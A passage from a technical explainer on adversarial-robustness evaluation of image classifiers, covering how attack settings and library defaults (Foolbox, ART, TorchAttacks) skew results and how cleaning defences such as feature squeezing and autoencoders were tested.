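| ImageNet, vision transformer | 71.1% | 63.5% | 76.0% |

These budgets are small enough that attacks' results differ even on undefended networks. SLIDE came last on the first five networks, all convolutional, but beat L1-APGD by more than seven points on the vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

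On adversarially trained networks, every attack succeeded less often and the ranking of the attacks changed again. On a CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 attacks, L1-APGD succeeded on 8.7% of images and SLIDE on 7.8%. On a network trained on attacks in three norms, SLIDE did slightly better, with 12.8% against 12.1% for L1-APGD. On a transformer trained on L-infinity attacks, L1-APGD succeeded on 28.5% of images and SLIDE on about 21%.

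Shirian and colleagues also capped the change to any single colour value, while keeping the same L1 budget. Across the six undefended networks and three attacks, a cap of 32/255 or tighter always preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. The typical largest change fell by about 80%, and the attacks spread their perturbations over more pixels. But against the transformers trained on L-infinity attacks, L1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is possibly because their training made them resistant to small changes spread over many pixels, which is what a cap forces. However, SLIDE lost nothing on the ImageNet transformer at a cap of 4/255, so this cannot fully explain the results.

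An attack can compensate for a cap on perturbation size only if the cap applies throughout the search. On CIFAR-10, FMN succeeded on 91.9% of images when a cap of 16/255 was enforced at every step. When Shirian and colleagues ran it without a cap and trimmed the finished perturbations to 16/255, it succeeded on 3.8%.

On the undefended vision transformer, adding a cap of 32/255 raised L1-APGD's success rate from 63.5% to 78.8%. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so at least 78.8% of the images were already vulnerable, and the uncapped search had missed many of them. More computation can reduce such misses. On 700 ImageNet images with the ResNet-50, five runs of L1-APGD raised its success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%.

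Combining attacks helps even when single attacks already succeed on almost every image. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly, one run of L1-APGD left 3.8% correctly classified and FMN left 4.3%, while AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, left 1.5%.

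## Running the attacks in Foolbox and other toolkits

Testers usually run Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE from a software library. If they keep the default settings, the library determines how long the attack searches and, in some versions, what its budget means. The default Carlini-Wagner search can be eighteen times as long in one version of Foolbox as in another.

### A toolbox built around the smallest perturbation

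Foolbox is a Python library of attacks that works with several machine-learning frameworks. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, argue that the most comparable measure of a network's robustness is the smallest perturbation that produces an adversarial example. They define robustness as the average of this smallest perturbation over $N$ images, where $d$ is a distance measure:

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_\delta d(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial}$$

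Any attack gives only an upper bound on $R$, so Rauber and colleagues advise running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found for each image. Running many attacks was difficult in 2017 because the code for many of them was unavailable or worked with only one framework.

The attacks in early versions of Foolbox tuned their own settings to find small perturbations. The fast gradient sign method, for example, normally needs a step size. According to *Gradient-based attacks* in the Foolbox 2 documentation, the library's version tried up to 1,000 increasing step sizes until the label changed. More complex attacks tuned only some of their settings, to save computation. Testers no longer had to choose a step size, but to measure accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget, they had to compare the size of each perturbation with that budget afterwards.

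Early versions also reported distances as averages over all pixel values. Carlini and Wagner's mean L2 distance of 1.76 for random targets on MNIST corresponds to a mean squared distance of $1.76^2/784$, or about 0.004. A reader who mistook 0.004 for an L2 norm would think the network was far more fragile than it is.

Rauber and colleagues ask testers to report the Foolbox version, the images, the attacks, any changed settings, the criterion for success and the distance measure. Even a minor version update can change benchmark results, so they advise comparing two networks only on the same version. For example, DDN, one of the faster successors to Carlini-Wagner, takes 100 steps by default in Foolbox 2, 10 in Foolbox 3.0.0, and 100 again in a later release of Foolbox 3.

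### A run in Foolbox 3

In Foolbox 3, the tester supplies the budgets. A Carlini-Wagner test of an ImageNet classifier takes three commands:

```python
model = foolbox.PyTorchModel(
    net.eval(), bounds=(0, 1),
    preprocessing=dict(mean=[0.485, 0.456, 0.406],
                       std=[0.229, 0.224, 0.225], axis=-3))
attack = foolbox.attacks.L2CarliniWagnerAttack()
raw, clipped, success = attack(
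    model, images, labels, epsilons=[0, 0.5, 1.0, None])
```

The first command wraps the network. `net.eval()` turns off random behaviour used only in training, and `bounds` gives the lowest and highest valid pixel values. If the images' pixel values run from 0 to 1 but the tester enters bounds of 0 and 255, the attack can produce values far outside that range.

Many ImageNet networks take normalised inputs, with a mean subtracted from each colour channel and the result divided by a standard deviation. The `preprocessing` argument makes the wrapper do this, so the attack still works on pixel values from 0 to 1. Normalising the images beforehand would change the scale of the budget. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a budget of 1 on normalised values allows a change of only 0.25 on the original scale.

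The second command chooses the attack and its norm. The third runs the attack and returns raw images, clipped images and success flags for each budget. The raw images are the attack's unmodified output. Foolbox produces the clipped images by shrinking any perturbation that exceeds the budget until it fits. The success flags show whether the network misclassifies each clipped image. A tester who states a budget should pass the clipped images through the cleaning step.

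The flags are also true for images that the network got wrong before the attack. Suppose a network classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly, and 941 flags are true after the attack. Accuracy under attack is then 5.9%. The attack success rate covers only the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so it is 891 out of 950, or 93.8%.

### What a budget does to Carlini-Wagner

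The Carlini-Wagner attack does not take a perturbation budget, so Foolbox 3 runs it once and then applies each budget to the finished perturbation. In the two-pixel example, the boundary lies at an L2 distance of 0.2. At a budget of 0.1, Foolbox halves the perturbation, which restores the correct label, so the success flag is false. A budget of `None` means no limit, so Foolbox leaves the perturbation unchanged.

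Cinà and colleagues instead count an image as a success if its perturbation is no larger than the budget. When $\kappa = 0$, the images lie just past the boundary, so the two rules nearly always agree. They can differ at higher confidence. With $\kappa = 1$, the perturbation in the two-pixel example has length 0.4. At a budget of 0.3, Foolbox shrinks the perturbation to 0.3, which still crosses the boundary, and records a success. Under the other rule, the attack fails. Foolbox's result is closer to the network's true robustness, but the shrunken image no longer has the confidence the tester asked for.

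To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, Cinà and colleagues search for the smallest budget at which each fixed-budget attack succeeds. For L1 attacks, they start with a budget of 10, double it after a failure and halve it after a success. Once they have both a failure and a success, they repeatedly try the midpoint between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that succeeded, for ten runs in total.

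### Default settings for Carlini-Wagner

The table gives the defaults for the L2 attack. MindArmour is a security toolkit for the MindSpore framework, and its values come from MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner*.

| Setting | Foolbox 2 | Foolbox 3 | Carlini's program | MindArmour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search steps for $c$ | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Iterations per value of $c$ | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
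| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Initial $c$ | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Confidence $\kappa$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Early stopping | on | on | off in one copy | on |
| Random start | no such setting | no such setting | no such setting | – |

At these defaults, attacking one image takes up to 5,000 gradient computations in Foolbox 2 and up to 90,000 in Foolbox 3. Carlini (2016), in *nn robust attacks*, notes that adjusting any of the settings to make the attack more effective also makes it slower.

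The number of search steps matters most for networks that are hard to fool. Carlini's program multiplies $c$ by ten after each failure, so nine failed runs take it from 0.001 to 100,000. With the same rule, five runs starting at 0.01 reach only 100. A network that needs a larger $c$ would then appear robust.

Fewer steps also make successful attacks less precise. Suppose the smallest $c$ that works lies between 0.1 and 1. Nine steps starting from 0.001 narrow it to an interval about 0.03 wide, while five starting from 0.01 leave one about 0.23 wide. The attack may then use a larger $c$ than necessary, which usually means a larger perturbation.

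Too few iterations can leave some pixels almost unchanged. For example, *attack_cw.py*, an L-infinity attack adapted from Foolbox 1.9, represents a black pixel by a tanh variable of about −7.25, where even a large change in the variable barely alters the pixel. The Adam optimiser can move a variable by at most about three times the learning rate per step. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.005, the variable has risen by no more than 1.6 and the pixel is still below 0.0001. Most of an MNIST image is black, so cutting the iterations this far prevents the attack from using most of the image.

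A larger learning rate moves pixels faster but gives less accurate results. With early stopping, Foolbox 2 ends a run if the loss has not fallen for a tenth of the allowed iterations. This saves time on easy images but can end a search on a temporary plateau.

The documentation for Foolbox 3 describes early stopping differently, as ending a run at the first adversarial example. An attack that stopped there could not go on to shrink the perturbation. The description is probably wrong, because on an undefended network Foolbox's Carlini-Wagner attack found perturbations almost as small as those from the best version Cinà and colleagues tested.

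Three requirements of Carlini's program can also cause a failed or misleading run:

- **Logits.** The network must output logits. If it ends in a softmax, the attack works on the margin between probabilities, a loss that often failed in Carlini and Wagner's own comparison.
- **Pixel range.** Carlini scales pixels from −0.5 to 0.5. If a tester supplies values from 0 to 1, the conversion to tanh variables produces undefined numbers for the brighter pixels.
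- **Target.** The program is targeted by default, while Foolbox accepts any wrong label, so the two sets of distances are not comparable.

### Default settings for SLIDE

Foolbox 2 includes SLIDE as `SparseL1BasicIterativeAttack`. Its defaults are much weaker than the settings Tramèr and Boneh used to test their networks.

| Setting | Foolbox 2 | Tramèr and Boneh |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile $q$ | 80% | random, from 80% to 99.5%, in CIFAR-10 training |
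| Iterations | 10 | 20 in CIFAR-10 training, 100 in testing |
| Step size | 0.05 | – |
| Random start | off | 20 or 40 starting points in testing |
| Budget | 0.3 | L1 norm of 10 on MNIST, 7.84 on CIFAR-10 |
| Search over budgets | on, 20 steps | none |

Tramèr and Boneh found that ten iterations were too few for a strong attack on CIFAR-10. With random starts off, every run begins at the original image, so repeating the attack normally produces the same result. A percentile of 80% changes about 157 of the 784 values in an MNIST image at each step. When Tramèr and Boneh compared attacks on MNIST, they used 98% or more, which changes at most about 16 values.

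The step size must suit the budget. Ten steps of 0.05 add up to 0.5, enough for a budget of 0.3. If a tester turns off the search, raises the budget to 1 and leaves the other settings unchanged, the attack can use at most half the budget.

The documentation for Foolbox 3 does not list SLIDE, but the attack may still be in the library. The documentation also omits the L1 version of projected gradient descent, which Cinà and colleagues ran from Foolbox. Testers who use SLIDE in Foolbox 3 should take its defaults from the code and report them.

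### What the budget means in Foolbox 2

Foolbox 2 runs SLIDE with a binary search over the budget unless the tester turns the search off. According to the documentation, the budget the tester enters is "only for initialization and automatically adapted" during the search. The search changes the budget and the step size together, keeping their ratio constant. A tester who enters 0.3 and keeps the other defaults therefore doesn't measure accuracy at 0.3, because the attack can count as a success even if the perturbation is much larger.

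SLIDE's images should also lie close to the decision boundary, because Foolbox 2 searches for the smallest budget that works and, by default, stops each run as soon as the label changes. A cleaning step can more easily restore the correct label for these images than for ones well past the boundary. A fixed-budget test requires setting both `binary_search` and `return_early` to `False`.

The documentation does not settle whether the L1 budget is a norm or a mean change per pixel value. It describes the budget only as a limit on the size of the perturbation. For a 28×28 image, the two units differ by a factor of 784:

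$$\text{mean change} = \frac{\|\delta\|_1}{784} \qquad \text{so an L1 norm of 10 is a mean change of } 0.0128$$

Indirect evidence favours reading the L1 budget in Foolbox 2 as a mean rather than a norm. Rauber and colleagues describe the L1 distance measure as a mean absolute difference, and Foolbox 2 uses the same default budget of 0.3 for its basic L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks. An L1 norm of 0.3 would allow a change of less than a third of the full range, even if the attack changed only one pixel. But a mean of 0.3 would also be odd, because on MNIST it corresponds to an L1 norm of 235, more than 23 times the budget that Tramèr and Boneh used.

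With the search off, a mistake about the budget's unit would make the test meaningless. If the budget is a mean and the tester enters 10, the limit is higher than any possible change to the image. If it is a norm and the tester enters 0.0128, the attack can barely change anything. To check the unit, a tester can run the attack with a budget of 0.01, both options off and enough steps to reach the limit, then add up the absolute changes to each image. The largest total should be close to 0.01 if the budget is a norm and 7.84 if it is a mean.

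### The same attack in different libraries

Libraries can produce different results even with similar settings. In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues compared five versions of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives each version's optimality, which measures how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any attack found. Success rates at an unlimited budget are in brackets. ART stands for Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

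| Network | Foolbox | Adversarial Library | CleverHans | ART | TorchAttacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.8% (100%) | 96.0% (100%) | 95.5% (100%) | 84.8% (99.5%) | 65.3% (100%) |
| Adversarially trained with data augmentation | 94.4% (100%) | 94.4% (99.9%) | 95.5% (99.2%) | 68.8% (61.2%) | 84.4% (72.9%) |
| Adversarially trained to resist unseen attacks | 77.0% (100%) | 81.3% (100%) | 95.2% (100%) | 88.6% (99.4%) | 44.8% (100%) |
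| k-winners-take-all | 67.3% (99.3%) | 79.0% (94.8%) | 61.2% (59.8%) | 58.0% (36.9%) | 69.3% (51.4%) |
| Certified defence | 58.3% (99.6%) | 58.2% (88.1%) | 44.0% (76.3%) | 46.6% (71.5%) | 60.3% (73.1%) |

Foolbox, the Adversarial Library and CleverHans perform almost equally on the undefended network but very differently on some defended ones. No library is best on every network. CleverHans has the highest optimality on both adversarially trained networks but the lowest on the certified one. On the k-winners-take-all network, a tester would report that 63.1% of the images withstood an unlimited attack using ART, but 0.7% using Foolbox.

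Part of ART's deficit comes from wasted computation. Cinà and colleagues found a version of Carlini-Wagner that computes the gradients of the two logits in the margin separately, which takes two backward passes through the network instead of one. Judging by the pass counts, this was probably ART's version, since ART used about 1,520 of its 2,000 passes on gradients. TorchAttacks instead stopped after 201 steps on the undefended network, leaving about four fifths of its passes unused.

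Most of these figures come from shortened searches, not from the libraries' default settings. Cinà and colleagues also recorded the best image from each search, even if the library would have returned a worse one from the last step. Some libraries may therefore do worse in ordinary use than the table shows.

Other attacks differ even more between libraries. APGD's average optimality for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 is 90.9% in its developers' version and 26% in ART. ART starts the search from five random points instead of one, which used up the permitted passes before the attack could try smaller budgets. Without a limit, the extra starts would take longer but not necessarily weaken the attack. For L2 attacks on ImageNet, the developers' version scored 36.2% using a cross-entropy loss, while the Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9% using a ratio of logit gaps.

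The quality of attack implementations can vary within a single library. On the undefended network, Foolbox's L1 version of FMN matched the original, at 97%, but its L2 version scored 66.2% against the original's 97.6%. Cinà and colleagues advise testers to inspect an implementation carefully before relying on it.

### Checks that expose a broken run

Some attacks fail without an error message. In AttackBench, TorchAttacks' L2 version of APGD made one forward pass per image on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and never computed a gradient. Its success rate was 5.2%, presumably from images that the network had already misclassified. A tester who relied on this result would have measured the undefended network's accuracy under attack as 94.8%. The cause may have been how the program handled batches of images. The L-infinity version failed in the same way in the main tests, but was among the best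 attacks when Cinà and colleagues ran it on one image at a time.

Running an attack at several budgets reveals failures of this kind. At a budget of zero, the share of success flags that are true must equal the classifier's error rate on unaltered images. A higher share suggests that the labels are wrong, or that the test normalises images differently from how they were normalised in training.

A fixed-budget attack's success rate should not fall as the budget grows, because every perturbation allowed at a budget of 1 is also allowed at 2. If the attack succeeds less often at 2, it has missed adversarial examples it could have found. If the success rate stops rising well below 100%, the steps may be too short. For example, twenty steps of 0.2 add up to 4, so any L1 budget above 4 would give the same result.

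With no limit on the budget, success must reach 100%, but a large finite budget can also reveal a faulty attack. Every pixel value is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an L2 budget of 14 or an L1 budget of 392 is enough to turn any 28×28 image completely grey. The classifier gives these identical images the same label, which can be correct for only about a tenth of a test set with ten equally common classes. If accuracy under attack is well above 10% at such a budget, the attack has failed.

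This check would have revealed the weakness of ART's Carlini-Wagner attack on the k-winners-take-all network, where it succeeded on only 36.9% of images. It would have missed the problem with TorchAttacks' version on the network trained to resist unseen attacks. That version fooled the network on every image, but its optimality was only 44.8% because its perturbations were much larger than necessary. Detecting this requires running a second attack and comparing the two at intermediate budgets. Rerunning the first attack with more iterations also helps, because a noticeable drop in accuracy means the original search was too short.

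## Accuracy recovered when the attack does not know about the cleaning step

A working attack leaves a bare classifier with almost no correct labels. If a tester then passes the finished images through a cleaning step and most of the labels come back, the result invites this argument:

1. The attack ruins the bare classifier.
2. Cleaning the attacked images restores its accuracy.
3. A real attacker could do no better than the attack in the test.
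4. The defence is therefore robust.

Running the classifier on the attacked images without the cleaning step shows whether the attack fools it. How much accuracy the cleaning step then recovers depends on the attack's settings as well as on the defence. The same step may restore nearly every correct label if the attack barely pushed the images past the decision boundary, but very few if it pushed them further.

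### Why images on the boundary are easy to repair

In the two-pixel linear classifier used to explain the Carlini-Wagner attack, the correct class leads by 1. With a confidence parameter $\kappa$ of 0, the attack changes the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16, just enough to remove that lead. If a cleaning step then shrinks both changes by 10%, they reduce the lead by only 0.9, so the correct class is ahead by 0.1 and the classifier again outputs the correct label. Shrinking the changes by only 1% would also restore the correct label.

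With $\kappa = 1$, the perturbation is twice as long and the wrong class leads by 1. Removing 10% of the perturbation leaves the wrong class ahead by 0.8, and the label returns only if the cleaning step removes more than half. For a linear classifier in which the correct class originally leads by $m$, the share to remove must exceed

$$\frac{\kappa}{m + \kappa}$$

| $\kappa$ | Length of perturbation | Share that cleaning must remove |
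|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | any |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | more than 20% |
| 1 | 0.40 | more than half |
| 4 | 1.00 | more than 80% |

For SLIDE, the budget plays the role of $\kappa$. In this example the L1 limit is 0.5, so cleaning must again remove more than half of the change.

Real cleaning steps alter the whole image rather than shrinking the perturbation evenly, and near the boundary an alteration can restore the correct label even if it removes none of the perturbation. In the example with $\kappa = 0$, a step that left the perturbation intact and added a random change equally likely to favour either class would restore the label about half the time. Foolbox's *FAQ* warns that, in rare cases, tiny differences in a computer's arithmetic are enough to change a network's label for an image near the boundary.

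### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested one of the first cleaning steps used against Carlini-Wagner, which replaced each pixel with the median of a 2×2 window. If three of the four pixels have the value 0.2 and an attack has raised the fourth to 0.9, the median is 0.2 and the change disappears.

They ran Carlini's program on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They kept its default settings, including $\kappa = 0$, but cut the L2 attack from 10,000 iterations to 1,000. The table gives accuracy under the untargeted attacks.

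| Classifier | No attack | L2 | L-infinity | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bare | 99.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, with median smoothing | 99.4% | 90.4% | 94.2% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, bare | 78.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, with median smoothing | 73.0% | 68.2% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Smoothing lowers accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images to 73.0%. The three attacks lower the smoothed classifier's accuracy only 2 to 7 percentage points below that.

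Xu and colleagues write that such a simple defence works so well partly because Carlini-Wagner changes the image as little as possible. They did not test an attacker who adapts to the smoothing, and they caution that their results do not rule out effective attacks. Their longer paper, *Feature Squeezing* (2017), also limits its claims to attackers who do not adapt.

Xu and colleagues preferred to use smoothing as a detector. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the classifier's probabilities before and after smoothing, and flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, it caught 99.3% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 1.7% of ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95.3% but also flagged a fifth of the ordinary images. Xu and colleagues suspect that their CIFAR-10 classifier was too inaccurate to give stable probabilities.

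*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reported that stronger configurations of existing attacks could get past the feature-squeezing detector with little visible distortion to the images. The detector's early success had therefore depended on the attacks being run at weaker settings.

### Cropping, smoothing and quilting ImageNet pictures

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five transformations on ImageNet. Two of them, JPEG compression and rounding each colour value to 3 bits, are simple forms of compression. The other three change the image more:

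- **Cropping** takes 30 random squares of 90×90 pixels from a 224×224 image, enlarges each one and averages the classifier's predictions.
- **Total variation minimisation** discards a random half of the pixel values and builds a smooth image that roughly fits the rest.
- **Quilting** rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches, taken from a library of a million patches of unattacked images.

Their Carlini-Wagner attack was short, with 100 iterations, a single value of $c$ and $\kappa = 0$, but they then multiplied the perturbation by a constant to reach a chosen size. In the two-pixel example, doubling the perturbation for $\kappa = 0$ gives the perturbation for $\kappa = 1$. Scaling therefore moved the images further past the boundary, which made this a harder test of cleaning than the one Xu and colleagues ran. A real network is not linear, though, so the best direction for reaching the boundary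 may not be the best one for going beyond it.

The classifier, a ResNet-50, labels about 76% of ordinary images correctly. Across Carlini-Wagner and three other attacks, cropping restored its accuracy to between 40% and 60%, while total variation minimisation and quilting restored it to between 30% and 40%. Accuracy with quilting hardly fell as the perturbations grew, but quilting severely reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

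Guo and colleagues suspected that the transformations themselves made images harder to classify, even when they removed the perturbation. The network's training images had included random crops but no quilted images, so they retrained it on transformed images. With quilting, the retrained network's accuracy was 70.1% without an attack and 64.1% on Carlini-Wagner images made for the original network.

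They then ran the attack on the retrained network, and accuracy fell to 30.5% with perturbations of the same average size, 6% of the image's L2 length. Neither attack accounted for the quilting, so access to the retrained network's weights was enough to halve the recovered accuracy.

Guo and colleagues expected total variation minimisation and quilting to resist attackers who knew about them, because both make random choices and neither has a useful gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner later defeated both by computing attacks through the transformations.

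### An autoencoder that preserves predictions

In a 2020 study, Vacanti and Van Looveren tested a learned cleaning step against both Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE, which they ran in Foolbox. They worked at the software company Seldon, which documents the defence on its page *Adversarial Auto-Encoder* as part of its open-source library Alibi Detect.

Their autoencoder rebuilds an MNIST or Fashion-MNIST image from 10 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image from 40. Vacanti and Van Looveren train it to preserve the classifier's probabilities, not the pixels. They measure the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where $p$ holds the probabilities for the input and $q$ those for the rebuilt image:

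$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. With two classes, it is 0.01 if the probabilities change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.85, 0.15), and 1.15 if they change to (0.2, 0.8). Training adjusts the autoencoder to lower the average divergence on ordinary images, while the classifier's weights stay fixed. This training doesn't require correct labels or adversarial examples.

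This objective does not require the rebuilt image to look like the original. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt image looks like noise to a person, but the classifier still assigns it the correct class. Vacanti and Van Looveren argue that the protection comes from this difference, because the attacker designs the perturbation for the region around the original image, while the rebuilt image lies elsewhere, where the boundaries between classes have different shapes.

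The same divergence serves as an adversarial score when the system is in use. If an attack has changed the label and the autoencoder restores it, the two sets of probabilities disagree and the score is high. The system then follows a simple rule:

- If the score is above a threshold, classify the rebuilt image.
- Otherwise, keep the classifier's label for the input.

The defender sets the threshold on ordinary images, so that the system flags only a small share of them.

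Vacanti and Van Looveren also tried two extensions. The first sharpens the classifier's probabilities before the autoencoder learns to match them, by raising each to a power and rescaling. They chose a power of 2, which turns (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) into (0.78, 0.20, 0.02). The second trains the autoencoder to match outputs computed from one of the classifier's inner layers as well as its final probabilities.

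### The recovered accuracies

The table gives accuracy in the grey-box tests, where the attacker knew the classifier but not the autoencoder. The plain autoencoder has the same design but learned to copy pixels. FGSM is the fast gradient sign method, with a limit of 0.3.

| Classifier (accuracy without attack) | Attack | Bare classifier | Plain autoencoder | Prediction-matching autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
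| MNIST (99.3%) | Carlini-Wagner | 0.6% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| | SLIDE | 0.0% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| | FGSM | 17.1% | 96.1% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (93.6%) | Carlini-Wagner | 10.5% | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| | SLIDE | 0.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| | FGSM | 5.3% | 90.1% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10, small network (80.2%) | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 60.2% | 75.5% |
| | SLIDE | 2.1% | 61.4% | 77.0% |
| | FGSM | 0.4% | 59.0% | 75.5% |
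| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 (93.2%) | Carlini-Wagner | 0.0% | 16.5% | 80.5% |
| | SLIDE | 0.0% | 16.6% | 81.6% |
| | FGSM | 0.0% | 16.2% | 77.7% |

Carlini-Wagner and SLIDE each reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-56, a deep network, from 93.15% on ordinary images to 0%. The autoencoder restored it to 80.5% under Carlini-Wagner and 81.6% under SLIDE. Sharpened probabilities raised these figures to 81.4% and 82.7%, and the inner-layer extension raised them to 81.5% and 83.6%. The inner-layer figures are for the best of four layers that Vacanti and Van Looveren tried. With the least helpful layer, the extension did not improve accuracy under Carlini-Wagner.

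FGSM left the bare MNIST classifier with 17.1% accuracy, far more than Carlini-Wagner or SLIDE did, but it left the lowest accuracy of the three once the autoencoder was in place. It also left the lowest defended accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and the ResNet-56. This may be because FGSM's larger, cruder changes are harder to clean away than the small ones that Carlini-Wagner searches for. An attack's strength against a bare classifier is therefore a poor guide to how severely it tests a cleaning step.

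### How the attacks were set

Vacanti and Van Looveren ran much shorter Carlini-Wagner searches than the Foolbox 2 default, which can compute up to 5,000 gradients per image.

| Carlini-Wagner setting | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial $c$ | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Search steps for $c$ | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Iterations per value of $c$ | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
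| Most gradient computations | 1,400 | 1,800 | 900 |

They list no value for $\kappa$, so they probably kept Foolbox's default of 0, which produces the images that are easiest to repair.

Carlini-Wagner left the bare classifier with 10.5% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, which is a sign that the search was faulty. The attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, so it should have fooled the classifier on almost every one. FGSM, which computes one gradient and can change each pixel by at most 0.3, left only 5.3% accuracy. FGSM therefore found adversarial versions of at least 5% of the test images that Carlini-Wagner missed. The settings are a likely cause. Foolbox's documentation warns that too few iterations "will require a large learning rate and will produce poor results", and the learning rate here was twenty times the default. But the same number of iterations and learning rate left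 only 0.6% accuracy on MNIST, so these settings cannot be the whole explanation.

The missed images also raise the defended accuracy slightly. When an attack fails, Foolbox returns no image, and the testers presumably kept the original in its place. If so, about a tenth of the "attacked" images were ordinary ones. Suppose that the autoencoder left all of their labels correct. Accuracy on the truly attacked images would then be

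$$\frac{92.1 - 10.5}{100 - 10.5} \approx 91.2\%$$

instead of 92.1%. The correction is small, but only because the autoencoder had restored most of the other labels too. With a weaker defence, failed attacks could make up much of the reported accuracy.

Vacanti and Van Looveren report the same SLIDE settings for every dataset: the 80th percentile, ten steps of 0.05 and an L1 limit of 0.1. Apart from the limit, these are the defaults in Foolbox 2, although they do not say which version of Foolbox they used.

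The limit of 0.1 cannot be a plain L1 norm, which would allow only a tiny total change, such as brightening one pixel by a tenth of the full range. SLIDE reduced the undefended MNIST network's accuracy to 0.01% under this limit. Tramèr and Boneh's combined attacks left another undefended MNIST network with 12.4% accuracy, even though they allowed a total change of 10, a hundred times as much.

Two features of Foolbox could explain the difference. The limit of 0.1 may be a mean change per pixel value, which corresponds to an L1 norm of 78 on MNIST, nearly eight times the budget that Tramèr and Boneh used. Or the default search over budgets may have been on, in which case 0.1 was only the starting point. The unit is even less certain on CIFAR-10, because each image was rescaled separately to a common mean and spread before classification. Foolbox scales such limits to the range of valid values,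 which is no longer 1 after this rescaling.

If the search was on, SLIDE would have produced images close to the decision boundary, which are easy to repair. If the search and early stopping were both off, it could have pushed the images far into the wrong class, and the recovered accuracy of 81.6% would be more impressive. The published settings do not show which happened, so readers cannot treat 81.6% as the accuracy at a known L1 budget.

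### What the plain autoencoder's 16% measures

The prediction-matching autoencoder beat the plain one by about 64 percentage points on the ResNet-56. Vacanti and Van Looveren attribute the gap to the plain autoencoder copying the perturbation along with the image.

Accuracy was 16.5% under Carlini-Wagner, 16.6% under SLIDE and 16.2% under FGSM. If the perturbation had survived, the classifier would mostly have repeated the attacker's wrong label, and accuracy would have been close to 0% and differed between attacks. It is more likely that the ResNet-56 cannot classify the rebuilt images reliably, attacked or not. Forty numbers hold too little information to reproduce the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image sharply.

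Results from the small CIFAR-10 network support this interpretation. The plain autoencoder is trained without a classifier, so it should produce similar images for both networks. Yet the small network labelled about 60% of the rebuilt images correctly, and the ResNet-56 about 16%. The networks probably differ in how well they classify blurred images. On this interpretation, most of the 64 points come from training the autoencoder to produce images that the ResNet-56 can classify correctly, and few from removing more of the perturbation.

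The FGSM tests at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 probably used almost the same attacked images, so they add less evidence than they appear to. Foolbox's version of the attack raises the step size only until the label changes, and a limit of 0.1 was already enough to fool the network on all but 1.4% of the images. With the plain autoencoder, accuracy on the ResNet-56 was 16.15% at all three limits.

The prediction-matching autoencoder's accuracy may also depend mainly on how well it reconstructs images. Its accuracy on the ResNet-56 varied only from 77.7% to 81.6% across the attacks in the table, so much of the drop from 93.2% could come from rebuilding the image rather than from the attack. Measuring accuracy on unattacked images sent through the autoencoder would test this directly. Vacanti and Van Looveren did this on MNIST and got 99.44%, slightly better than the classifier alone, but their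 CIFAR-10 tables have no such figure.

### The decision rule lowers the figure

The accuracies in the table are for the autoencoder alone. Seldon's Alibi Detect example, *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10*, reproduces the 80.48% and 81.59% by sending every attacked image through the autoencoder, whatever its score. In a deployed system, the attacked images are not identified in advance, so the score threshold has to determine which images are corrected.

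The example then tests the rule on a mixture of 1,600 ordinary images and 400 Carlini-Wagner images. The threshold is 2.67, which flags 5% of the ordinary test images. The bare classifier labels 1,476 of the 2,000 images correctly (73.80%), and the system with the rule labels 1,641 correctly (82.05%).

If the rule had corrected 80.5% of the 400 attacked images, it would have gained about 322 correct classifications. Some of the shortfall may come from ordinary images that the rule flagged and that were then misclassified after passing through the autoencoder. The rule probably flagged about 80 of the 1,600 ordinary images. Even if all 80 went from right to wrong, the rule corrected at most about 245 of the attacked images, or 61%, so it must have left many of the others unflagged.

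Images near the boundary may explain this, because the score can be low for them even when the autoencoder restores the correct label. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked image a probability of 0.5 for each of two classes, and gives the rebuilt image 0.99 for the correct class and 0.01 for the wrong one. The score is

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

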